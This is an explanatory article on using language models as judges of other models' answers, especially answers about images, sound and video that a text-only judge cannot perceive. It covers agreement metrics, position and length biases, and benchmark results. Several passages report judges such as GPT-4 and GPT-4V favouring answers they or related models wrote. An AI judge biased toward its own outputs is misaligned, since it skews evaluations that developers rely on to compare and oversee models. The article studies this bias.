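# Language models as judges of images they cannot see, and their preference for their own outputs

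## How a language model is used to grade answers

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To compare models, developers give each one the same questions and grade the answers. Since 2023, they have often used another language model to do the grading. They call this model a judge and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge reads a question with one or more answers and returns a score or names the better answer. Judges now also grade answers about pictures and videos, sometimes without access to the picture, and they grade answers that they or closely related models wrote.

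Language models are used as graders because most of what people ask a chat assistant has no single right answer. A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but it cannot mark a travel post about Hawaii, and it does badly even with short factual answers once models put them into full sentences. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) put 400 trivia questions to nine models and compared several ways of marking the responses. A program that accepted only exact matches with a listed answer agreed with human graders about 26 percentage points less often than the graders agreed with one another.

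People can grade open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of using a language model instead. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions ranging from creative writing to mathematics, and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They then measured how often the choices of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, matched those votes.

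### Scores, choices and reference answers

A judge can score one answer by itself, for example from 1 to 10, or choose the better of two, usually with the option of a tie. It can also rank a longer list of answers. These formats can be converted into one another. For example, *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) explains that a ranking can be produced by sorting scores or by running a tournament of pairwise choices. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 judgments per question, while scoring each answer separately takes ten. But a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss a small difference between two good ones, and its scale may shift when the developer updates the model.

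To compare two answers, Zheng and colleagues instruct the model to act as an impartial judge and weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The model should give a brief explanation, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. Suppose the question is why bread dough rises. Answer A says that yeast gives off gas, which the dough traps. Answer B, twice as long, says that the warm air of the kitchen inflates the dough. The model might reply: "Answer A gives the correct cause. Answer B is more detailed, but warmth only speeds up the yeast. Verdict: A."

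The prompt can also contain a reference answer for the judge to compare with the answer it is grading. This helps most obviously when the judge would otherwise have to solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had written before seeing the answers it was to grade. The gain is smaller on less clear-cut tasks. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that a reference answer raised the average accuracy of eleven open-source judges, measured against human labels, from 67.8% to 73.6%.

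### Checking the judge

The simplest test of a judge is how often it gives the same verdict as a person. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, those figures drop to 66% and 63%, partly because three possible verdicts leave more room to disagree than two. Random guessing would reach 50% without ties and 33% with them, so the percentages are hard to interpret without the guessing rate.

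For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a judge that scores every answer exactly two points lower than a person does will correlate perfectly with that person but never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first filter, then measures whether the scores themselves agree.

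Correlation can also describe how closely a judge's ranking of whole models matches people's ranking. Ranking models is easier than grading single answers because errors that affect all models alike leave the order intact, so a judge said to agree with people may agree only on the ranking. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, a simple program that accepted any response containing a listed answer ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, although its verdicts on individual responses were mediocre.

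The usual correction for guessing is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the agreement that two graders would reach if each kept their own overall proportion of verdicts but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Take 400 answers that a person and a judge each mark as correct or wrong:

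| | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 335 | 25 |
| Person: wrong | 15 | 25 |

The person and the judge agree on 335 + 25 = 360 answers, or 90%. The person accepts 90% of all answers and the judge accepts 87.5%, so by chance both would accept 0.9 × 0.875 = 78.75% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.125 = 1.25%, for a total expected agreement of 80%. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, meaning the judge achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would also agree with this person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

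In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreed with each other on 90.8% of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.453. Agreement also varies with the material being judged. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several collections of answers with known verdicts. GPT-4o reached 88.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.745 on RewardBench, a collection of better and worse answers to general instructions, but only 66.7% and 0.309 on JudgeBench, where the label depends on objective correctness. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies. It also reports that the kappa of one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it had to validate.

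Kappa drops when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict, even if the judge makes few mistakes, so no single value marks a good judge. Thakur and colleagues instead used Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement slightly differently. One of their judges, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people on well over 80% of responses but had a Scott's pi of only 0.59.

### Position and length

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. In most of the others, it favoured whichever answer came first.

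Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers whether or not they are better. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded repeats of the same content, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 9%.

Newer judges still show position bias, but to very different degrees. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in five languages, found that judges favoured the first answer on average in every language and for every criterion. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, swapped the order of two news summaries and found that between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Repeating the same prompt does not reveal this bias. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the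 most consistent across runs but also had the strongest position bias. The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only when both verdicts agree.

The evidence on length bias is less settled. Among the summaries that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer of two won 74% of decided comparisons. This fell to 57% when they held all summaries to a fixed length budget. But a longer summary may cover more of the article, so bias may not account for all of the 74%. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of their 21 judges, but they used a single prompt and warn against generalizing from the result.

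### How an image reaches a model

A language model computes on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text, needs the image in the same form. In the common design, software cuts the image into a grid of small squares, and a separate network, the visual encoder, turns the squares into lists of numbers that capture colours, shapes and objects. Another trained layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The model then processes the image and the question as one sequence. Any detail the encoder misses is unavailable to the rest of the model. In *PROMETHEUS-VISION*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model as a judge and attributed its weakness on charts and diagrams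 partly to its encoder.

A model built only for text has no such encoder, so a person or another model has to put the image into words. This text, here called the description, may be a one-line caption, a list of objects with their positions, or a detailed account. When Lee and colleagues tested text models as judges of answers about images, they first had a vision-language model caption each image. They objected that this takes an extra model call and that errors in the caption carry over into the verdict. Omissions are also a problem. If the caption is "a man on a bicycle" and the answer mentions his red helmet, the judge cannot check whether that detail is correct or invented.

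A text-only judge does not receive the image, either because it cannot take images or because the researchers withhold them. An image-aware judge receives the image itself. Leading models have accepted images for years, so researchers who use a text-only judge today usually do so by choice.

Cost is one reason to give the judge a description instead of the image. Judges write short verdicts, so most of the cost comes from the input, as Norman and colleagues note. An image can add hundreds of tokens or more to that input, a video far more, and a judge that sees the image needs it again for every answer it grades. A description has to be written only once. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, captioning the images cost $0.63 in total, while judging cost about $3.95 for each of the 21 models tested. The saving is smaller if the description is long.

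A good reference answer can also make the image unnecessary for grading. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program first searches the response for the reference answer. If that is inconclusive, GPT-4o-mini decides whether the two texts mean the same thing, which does not require the image. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the same principle in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* for 522 questions about what people infer from an image or video at a glance, such as why someone stops running after a bus. Their judge, Claude Opus 5, by default receives the question, the response, a human-written reference answer and a list of required points, but not the image or video. When Claude Opus 5 took the test itself, with the images and videos, it solved only 30.5% of the tasks, so its own interpretation of the scenes would have been a poor basis for grading.

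Some models accept still images but not video or sound. Guo and colleagues had to give sampled frames to any model they tested that could not read video files. A judge that cannot process a recording at all can only work from a transcript or a written description of it.

A reference answer works best when the question has a definite answer. A model asked to describe a whole scene may mention a dozen true details that no reference answer contains, and the judge must then rely on a description of the image. Can a model use only a description to grade answers about an image, or about another medium it cannot perceive? If it can, what does that show about separating reasoning from seeing?

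The choice of judge also raises the questions of whether judges favour outputs that they or related models wrote, how researchers can measure this, and what reduces it. Six of the 25 models that Guo and colleagues ranked come from Anthropic, the developer of their judge, and one of the six is the judge itself. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 rated its own answers more highly than people did, but they could not tell whether this was bias. These questions and the earlier ones both apply to the well-known evaluation of the vision-language model LLaVA from the same year, in which GPT-4 graded answers about images it had never seen against reference answers it had written itself.

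## Grading an answer about an image from a written description of it

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which could hold a conversation about a picture. The researchers used GPT-4 to grade LLaVA's open-ended answers. Their version of GPT-4 accepted only text, so they gave it a written description in place of each image.

### The LLaVA evaluation

Each test item has an image, a description of that image and a question. The evaluation then takes three steps:

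1. The candidate model, for example LLaVA, receives the image and the question and writes an answer.
2. Text-only GPT-4 receives the description and the question and writes a reference answer.
3. Text-only GPT-4 receives the question, the description and both answers. It scores each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explains its scores.

Some of the images come from COCO, a large public collection of annotated photographs. For these, the description is several short captions and a list of objects with their positions. One photograph shows people loading a car in an underground garage. A caption reads "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV", and the list places a person at [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]. These numbers mark the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box around the person, as fractions of the picture's width and height.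 GPT-4 can work out from them that the person is right of centre, but not what the person is wearing.

The relative score is the candidate's score divided by the reference's. If GPT-4 gives the candidate 7 and the reference 9, the result is 7/9, or 77.8%. Liu and colleagues treat the reference as an approximate upper bound, since GPT-4 wrote it from a correct description and did not have to recognize anything in the picture. The percentage compares ratings and is not the share of questions the candidate got right. A model that made one small mistake in every answer could score 7 against 9 each time and reach 77.8%. A score of 100% would mean only that GPT-4 rated the candidate as highly as its own answers. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, graded both sets, and also generated LLaVA's training data, which could bias the scores.

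Liu and colleagues built two benchmarks this way. For the first, they took 30 COCO photographs and had GPT-4 write three questions about each. For the second, which they named "In-the-Wild", they collected 24 more varied images, including memes, paintings and sketches, and paired each with a long description prepared by hand. LLaVA's relative scores were:

| Type of question | COCO (30 images, 90 questions) | In-the-Wild (24 images, 60 questions) |
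|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 83.1% | 57.3% |
| Detailed description | 75.3% | 52.5% |
| Complex reasoning | 96.5% | 81.7% |
| All | 85.1% | 67.3% |

Two earlier vision-language models, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, scored 38.1% and 19.1% on the In-the-Wild images. LLaVA scored only 21.5% on COCO before training on the conversations, descriptions and reasoning examples that GPT-4 wrote.

In both columns, LLaVA did best on reasoning and worst on detailed description. The most likely reason is that answering a reasoning question takes only a few facts from the picture and a lot of general knowledge, while a detailed description makes many separate claims about the picture. But we cannot tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from LLaVA's mistakes and how much from correct details the judge could not confirm.

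Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade one set of LLaVA's In-the-Wild answers three times. The overall score averaged 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the grading was highly repeatable. Repeatable grades can still be wrong, because any detail missing from the written description is missing each time GPT-4 grades the answers.

### The limit set by the description

A judge that sees only a caption cannot check details the caption leaves out. Suppose two photographs share the caption "a man on a bicycle", but the man's helmet is red in one and blue in the other. If a model says that the helmet is red for both photographs, the judge receives identical text each time and cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one.

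This can be stated for any judge of this kind. Let Q be the question, D the description and A the answer. Let V be the right verdict, meaning the one that a grader who knew everything about the image would give, and J the judge's verdict. If the judge receives only Q, D and A, then

P(J ≠ V) ≥ E[1 − max<sub>v</sub> P(V = v | Q, D, A)]

The left side is the judge's error rate. The right side is the probability that the most likely verdict is wrong, averaged over all combinations of question, description and answer. This average, called the Bayes error, is the lowest error rate that any such judge can reach. Given the text, a judge can do no better than always return the most probable verdict, and any randomness in its choices only mixes in less probable ones.

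Suppose the judge receives the cyclist's description and the answer "a red helmet", and the helmet is red in 70% of such cases. The judge does best by always accepting the answer, and it is then wrong in the other 30%. If one item in ten is like this and the descriptions are enough to grade all the others correctly, no judge can have an error rate below 3% on the whole test.

A more capable judge can get closer to this floor but not below it, because only more information about the image lowers the floor. A reference answer that GPT-4 writes from the same description adds no information about the image, though it may still help the judge reason, as GPT-4's own solutions did when Zheng and colleagues had it grade mathematics. But a reference answer from someone who has seen the image can contain facts that the description lacks.

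The formula includes A because the candidate's answer is also a source of information. If a model is nearly always right about colours, its answer that the helmet is red is good evidence that the helmet is red. A judge can also answer some questions about images from general knowledge, without a description. Liu and colleagues found such questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where text-only GPT-4 corrected some of LLaVA's mistakes.

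One of the In-the-Wild images, of an open refrigerator, is a good test of the limit. Liu and colleagues first ask for the brand of the blueberry yogurt. The description gives it as Fage, so the judge can mark any answer with confidence, although LLaVA has to read a small label to get it right. The second question is whether the fridge contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt. The description lists a box of strawberries and three yogurts: a large non-fat one, a small blueberry one, and another small one whose brand and flavour are "unknown".

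LLaVA answered yes. Liu and colleagues count this as a mistake and suggest that LLaVA had detected strawberries and yogurt but not how they were related. But the description would also fit a refrigerator where the unidentified cup is strawberry yogurt. A judge with only this text can call the answer unsupported, or guess that it is wrong because most yogurt is some other flavour, but it cannot establish that the answer is wrong. If one such cup in five were strawberry, and LLaVA said yes whatever the flavour, a judge that always rejected the answer would be wrong one time in five.

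Giving the judge the photograph might not solve the problem. The description was meant to be extremely detailed, so its author presumably could not read the label. Seeing the image helps a judge only when the missing detail is visible in it.

This problem affects the COCO questions less, because GPT-4 wrote them from the same kind of captions and object positions that the judge later receives, so it could hardly ask about a yogurt label that no caption mentioned. The problem can still affect the candidate's answers, because LLaVA sees the whole picture and may mention details missing from the judge's description.

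Some evaluations deal with unconfirmed details by a fixed rule. Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh (2025), in *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 grade 762 machine-written image descriptions by comparing them with descriptions written by people. One of their two scores is

0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × completeness − hallucination penalty

where each term runs from 0 to 1. A hallucination is normally a detail that a model has made up. Here the penalty also covers any detail that the human text does not mention. Take a description that is fully accurate and complete but adds something true that the human writer left out. If the judge sets the penalty at 0.3, the score falls from 1 to 0.7. The rule makes grading more predictable, but it treats the human text as a full inventory of the image.

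### Giving the judge better text

Other researchers soon tried to give the judge text that left less doubt about the image. As measurements of the judges, their results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has since replaced the versions of GPT-4 they used several times. Researchers still face the same choice of what to give the judge.

The most direct approach is to describe the image more thoroughly. For *TouchStone*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote 908 questions on tasks ranging from recognizing landmarks to composing poems about a picture, and had people annotate the images in detail. The rest of the procedure resembles LLaVA's. GPT-4 writes a reference answer from the annotation, then scores the candidate's answer against it twice, switching the order of the two answers.

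To check GPT-4's judgments, Bai and colleagues collected three human ratings for each of 600 answers, which came from three models answering 200 questions. GPT-4, which saw none of the images, matched the majority verdict 72.2% of the time, while the consistency among the human ratings was 78.4%.

Agreement was higher for basic recognition than for harder tasks, and higher for weak candidate models than for strong ones. Bai and colleagues conclude that better models will need a more powerful judge. Another possible cause is that the judge has only the written description. A strong model may notice correct details that the annotator left out, and even a more powerful judge could not verify them. The agreement figures do not show which explanation is right, and each would require a different remedy.

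One of their examples shows how a judge handles a detail missing from the written description. The image is a guide to slicing beef, and its annotation includes the instruction to cut across the grain. One answer gives that instruction. The other recommends smaller, more manageable pieces and refers to a ruler drawn on the meat. GPT-4 gave the first answer 8 and the second 5. It correctly objected that the second answer ignored the grain, and it also objected that the description contained no ruler. The second answer probably invented the ruler, since the picture has labels and direction marks on the beef. But GPT-4 could have made the same objection to a real ruler that the annotator had overlooked.

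In *VisIT-Bench*, Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed people each image with its instruction and asked them to describe whatever a reader without the image would need to carry out the instruction. One instruction was a question about whether a wheelchair user would find it easy to enter a shop. BLIP-2, used as a captioning program, produced "a sign on a brick wall", while the human writer described two portable ramps bridging the step between the pavement and the doorways.

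For 150 images, Bitton and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the question from each kind of caption. It answered correctly 91% of the time with the human captions and 31% with BLIP-2's. Although this tested answering rather than judging, it measures how often the caption contains the information the question requires. If GPT-4 cannot tell from "a sign on a brick wall" whether there is a ramp, it cannot check an answer that claims there is one.

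GPT-4 can answer incorrectly even when the caption is good. Across the whole collection, reviewers who found a mistake in GPT-4's answer recorded whether the caption lacked detail or GPT-4 had misused it. For questions about a single image, captions were at fault in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 3.8%. For questions about several images, the figures were 6.0% and 30.0%. In one case, the caption gave the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, but GPT-4 wrongly answered a question about a possible capture. A better model could avoid mistakes like that one, but a caption that lacked detail would limit it as much as it limited GPT-4.

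GPT-4 judged pairs of answers using the question and the caption, and saw each pair in both orders. Bitton and colleagues compared its choices with those of five people on 690 pairs. On the 336 pairs where all five people agreed, GPT-4 made the same choice 93% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched them 60% of the time, and BERTScore, an older program that compares an answer with a reference by meaning, matched them 80% of the time. The 93% is not comparable with TouchStone's 72.2%, because the unanimous pairs are the clearest cases and make up less than half of the sample.

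Adding a reference answer to the prompt made the agreement slightly worse. This is not very surprising, since GPT-4 had written the reference from the same caption and people had only checked it for errors. Leaving the references out of the prompt also allowed Bitton and colleagues to include them in the comparisons as if another model had written them. GPT-4 then ranked the systems in the same order as people did, but it preferred other models' answers to its own references less often. For example, people preferred LLaVA's answer to the GPT-4 reference in 26% of comparisons, and GPT-4 did so in 19%. Bitton and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favour answers that resemble its own.

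Writing a caption for each question takes labour, and it also limits what the judge can check. Another question in the collection asks which colour of candy is in a bowl but missing from a spoon. The caption lists the colours in the bowl and then those on the spoon, so the judge only has to compare two lists. The human writer has already looked at the image and decided which details matter. If an answer also describes the table under the bowl, the judge cannot use the caption to check that description.

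*MM-Vet* (2023) gives its judge, GPT-4, the question, a reference answer and the candidate's answer, but no description of the image. The benchmark has 218 questions about 200 images. People wrote most of the reference answers, and some came from the internet. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, guided by seven worked examples in the prompt. In one example, the reference gives two solutions to an equation, −1 and −5, and an answer that gives only one of them scores 0.5.

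The benchmark's own test of this judge used 138 questions that people could mark objectively, all answered by a single system. GPT-4's scores differed from the human ones by 0.042 on average, where the largest possible difference is 1. The average difference was 0.178 for GPT-3.5 and 0.273 for a program that looked for keywords. LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, did worse than the keyword program, with an average difference of 0.307, even though its prompt included the correct answer.

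The judge needs to know nothing else about the photograph of the price sign if the reference answer is "13.6 or 13.7" gallons of petrol. A reference answer helps less with the benchmark's open-ended questions, such as when someone might use a particular meme, because these have many other good answers. The 138 objective questions do not test how well the judge grades open-ended ones.

### Sound

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the same method for recordings in *AIR-Bench*, which tests models that take sound as input and answer in text. Their judge, GPT-4, could not process audio, so they gave it the written information that came with each recording. For speech, this was a transcript and the speaker's age, gender and emotion; for natural sounds, a caption; and for music, a caption and the instruments. They took this information from existing human-checked collections because a program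 that extracted it from the audio could have introduced errors.

Some of the recordings combine two clips, such as a voice and background music. The original information about each clip doesn't cover how it relates to the other, so Yang and colleagues set the volume and timing of the mix and noted which clip was louder and which came first. Without these labels, the judge could not have graded an answer about the order of the sounds.

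GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for more than 2,000 open-ended questions and scored each model's answers from 1 to 10. On 200 of these questions, three people listened to the recordings and chose between the answers of two models, with ties allowed. GPT-4's scores matched their choices more than 70% of the time. On 400 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 98.2% of the time, but it only had to identify which option a model had picked, which doesn't require the recording.

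The results also show that when the questions come from the same text as the grading, a model given only a transcript can outscore models that process the audio directly. On the open-ended questions about speech, GPT-4 scored 7.54 by answering from a transcript made by Whisper, a speech recognition program, while the best audio model scored 7.04. Yang and colleagues explain that these questions mostly concern the words spoken. On their multiple-choice questions about speech, which also cover the speaker's age, gender and emotion, GPT-4 with Whisper got 53.6% right and the best audio model got 63.4%. GPT-4 graded its own answers on the open-ended questions, so self-preference may also have contributed to its lead there.

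*CLAIR-A* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for a simpler task, grading one-sentence captions of sounds. It adapts *CLAIR* (2023), which had GPT-3.5 and other models grade captions of images. In *CLAIR-A*, GPT-4o reads a caption and several human-written captions of the same recording, then scores from 0 to 100 how likely they are to describe the same sound. On pairs of captions for which people had chosen the better one, it made the same choice 79.7% of the time in one set, Clotho-Eval, and 86.6% in another, AudioCaps-Eval.

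On Clotho-Eval, GPT-4o was right on 97.1% of pairs in which one human caption was correct and the other was wrong. It was right on only 62.4% of pairs in which both captions were human-written and correct, where chance is 50%. The reference captions were enough to catch a false description but gave little help in choosing between two true ones. Older programs did no better on these pairs, and which of two correct captions is better may often be a matter of taste.

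Part of the overall figure has nothing to do with GPT-4o's understanding of sound. GPT-4o often gave both captions the same score, and a tie counted as a wrong choice. Its accuracy on Clotho-Eval was 68.3% without tie-breaking and 77.6% when ties were broken at random. The final 79.7% came from adding a fraction of the score from FENSE, an older caption-grading program that reached 75.7% by itself.

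Models that judge sound no longer have to rely on text. In *CAF-Score* (2026), a model that can process audio rates a caption from 0 to 1 against the recording itself. The prompt comes from an earlier method for grading image captions, with the word "image" changed to "audio".

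## How often a judge without the image agrees with people and with judges that have it

A judge can grade answers to a question about an image with the image, with a description of it, or with neither. If the judge agrees with people less often with the description than with the image, the description probably left something out. The condition with neither measures how often the judge agrees with people using only the question and the answers. Without this baseline, the other agreement rates are hard to interpret, because the wording of two answers is often enough to predict which one people will prefer.

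### An early test of all three conditions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the three conditions when models that accept images were still new. They had vision-language models respond to 4,414 instructions about photographs, charts, mathematical figures and other images, and six of the researchers graded the responses. The same models, along with several others, then acted as judges. They scored single responses from 1 to 5, chose the better of two, or ranked several. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, came closest to the human grades:

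| GPT-4V's agreement with people | Image | Description | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.490–0.557 | 0.435 | 0.299 |
| Same choice between two, ties included | 63.6–68.3% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| Same choice between two, ties excluded | 77.3–80.6% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| Distance between rankings (lower is better) | 0.325–0.361 | 0.400 | 0.394 |

The columns come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little. The ranges in the image column give two averages, one over all 14 collections of images and one over the ten that the study began with. The other two columns use a much smaller sample of 612 single responses, 425 pairs and 110 sets for ranking. Chen and colleagues are also slightly unclear about which model wrote the descriptions. They name GPT-4V in one passage and three text models in another, but the text models could not have seen the images.

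As expected, GPT-4V's scores correlated best with people's when it had the image, less well when it had a description and worst when it had neither. The gap between 0.435 and 0.299 is too large to be chance in a sample of about 600. Surprisingly, in the choices without ties, GPT-4V agreed with people about as often when it had neither as when it had a description, and more often than when it had the image.

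Chen and colleagues write that descriptions significantly improved text models' performance as judges. Their results support this for GPT-4V's scores, but the scores of three weaker judges got worse. The correlation with people fell from 0.126 to 0.060 for LLaMA-2-70B, from 0.151 to 0.054 for Mixtral and from 0.223 to 0.154 for GPT-3.5. Mixtral's agreement with people on choices without ties also fell, from 73.1% to 54.3%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues do not explain these declines. A long description makes the prompt harder to follow, and these models may have been too weak to use it.

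### Why agreement survives without the image

Part of the answer lies in which pairs the figures cover. With neither image nor description, GPT-4V agreed with people on 49.1% of pairs when ties counted and on 86.8% when they did not. Let s be the share of pairs that remain after the ties are gone. The agreements among the remaining pairs cannot outnumber the agreements among all pairs, so

0.868 × s ≤ 0.491, which gives s ≤ 0.57

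The figure of 86.8% therefore leaves out at least 43% of the pairs. For the image condition, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 15% to 18%. A judge that calls a tie whenever it is unsure will show high agreement on the remaining pairs. GPT-4V also gave no usable verdict on 70 of the 425 pairs when it had neither image nor description, but gave one on all 425 when it had a description. If the 70 missing pairs were the difficult ones, leaving them out raised its agreement further.

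With ties included, GPT-4V agreed with people most often when it had the image. Without any visual information, it still agreed with them on almost half of the pairs, well above the 33% expected from guessing.

In one of the study's examples, four models were asked which year appears at the top of a magazine, and all answered 2014. Two supported this by quoting the printed dates, but one gave the closing date as 10 June and the other as 1 June. A judge without the picture could see that the answers agree on the year and that two offer evidence, which is enough for a plausible ranking. It could also notice the conflicting dates, but it couldn't tell which was right. GPT-4V, which had the picture, treated 1 June as a misreading and ranked that answer last.

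Length is another cue in the text. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 expand some answers without changing their meaning, the scores GPT-4V gave them rose by 0.6 points on average, and those Google's Gemini gave rose by 0.75. GPT-4V also slightly favoured its own answers, and it may be able to do this without seeing the image.

Judges can learn such cues in training. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. Reward models that took images as well as text learned shortcuts from the text alone. The shortcuts worked well on data like the training data and poorly on other data, so a test that resembles the training data would not reveal the problem.

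High agreement with people does not show that a judge checked an answer against the image. Suppose the text alone is enough to identify the better answer in 80% of pairs, and the other 20% depend on a visual detail. A judge without the image gets half of those remaining pairs right by guessing and reaches 90% overall. A judge that inspects the image and gets three quarters of those pairs right reaches 95%. The difference is only five points on the whole test, but 25 points on the pairs that require the image.

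Some of the 72.2% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported for TouchStone, and of the 93% that Bitton and colleagues reported for VisIT-Bench, may also have come from the answers rather than from the descriptions. Attaching the image does not guarantee that a judge uses it. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), four open-weight judges changed only 24% of their verdicts when a blank image replaced the original.

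### Web pages and videos

A later study repeated the comparison with web agents, language models that operate a browser to carry out tasks. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 attempts at tasks as successful or not. The judge, GPT-4o mini, read the goal and the agent's actions and reasoning. It also received the final web page as a screenshot, as structured text, in both forms, or not at all.

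Lù and colleagues report precision, the share of attempts the judge called successful that were, and recall, the share of successful attempts that the judge recognized. F1, which combines the two, was 71.7 with the page's text, 70.8 with the screenshot, 70.6 with both and 66.7 with neither. Removing the page lowered F1 by only four or five points, presumably because the agent's record of its own actions shows most of what happened. But that record can mislead the judge. In every condition, of the attempts the judge called successful, the experts had marked more than a third as failures.

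In the same study, GPT-4o judged the attempts from either a screenshot or a caption of it, using an earlier team's method. The F1 scores were almost identical, at 69.5 and 69.7. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks that require looking, such as buying the television with the widest bezel, precision was higher with the screenshot (61.2%) than with the caption (56.0%). With Lù and colleagues' own method, however, GPT-4o did slightly better on these tasks from the page's text (63.0%) than from the screenshot (60.7%). Web pages are unusually favourable to a text-only judge because much of what they display is already text.

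Results for video are less favourable to judges that can't see it. In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave text-only judges from the Qwen3 family detailed descriptions written by a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and compared them with judges from the Qwen2.5-VL family that saw frames from the videos. The text-only judges did reasonably well on two of the four tests but worse overall. On questions about long videos, they scored correct answers only slightly above wrong ones. Waheed and colleagues conclude that a judge of answers about video needs the video.

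Some of the difference may come from the models as well as their input. The text-only models had at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest video judge had 72 billion. Several smaller models that saw the frames also struggled with the long videos. Still, a larger loss is to be expected, because a description of a long video has to leave out far more than a description of a photograph.

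In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025), text-only judges with reference answers gave video models much lower scores than did judges that were video models and could see the video. The paper suggests the stricter grading may be more accurate. But a text-only judge would also give low scores if it penalized every detail missing from its reference answer, so the low scores alone do not show which judges were right.

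### Replacing the captions with images

A cleaner test keeps the judge fixed and changes only what it receives. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They study "mirages", in which a model answers a question as if the picture supported the answer, although the picture is blank or shows something else. For example, when asked which bright white structures form an X, a model that had received the wrong medical image replied that they were probably the vertebral bodies of the spine.

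Ahmed and colleagues call their judge, GPT-5.5, "image-aware", but it normally works without the image. It reads the question, the answer and a caption of the picture that the tested model actually received, and it is told whether that picture was blank or unrelated to the question. The captions, written by Qwen3-VL-32B, have at most twelve words and name only the type of picture and its main subject. The judge answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model said that the picture was blank or unrelated, and a fixed rule turns its replies into a verdict.

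To test whether the captions affected the verdicts, Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same 12,000 answers again with the pictures instead of the captions. The answers came from four versions of one vision-language model, each given the same 3,000 blank or wrong pictures.

| Picture the model received | Agreement | Kappa | Mirage only with caption | Mirage only with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
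| Blank | 99.8% | 0.993 | 4 | 5 |
| From a different field | 98.3% | 0.962 | 45 | 22 |
| From the same field | 95.5% | 0.910 | 113 | 66 |
| All | 97.9% | 0.951 | 162 | 93 |

The blank pictures, a third of the total, are easy to judge. Without them, agreement is still 96.9%. Most disagreements involve a wrong picture from the same field, such as one chest X-ray in place of another, because a short caption barely distinguishes the two.

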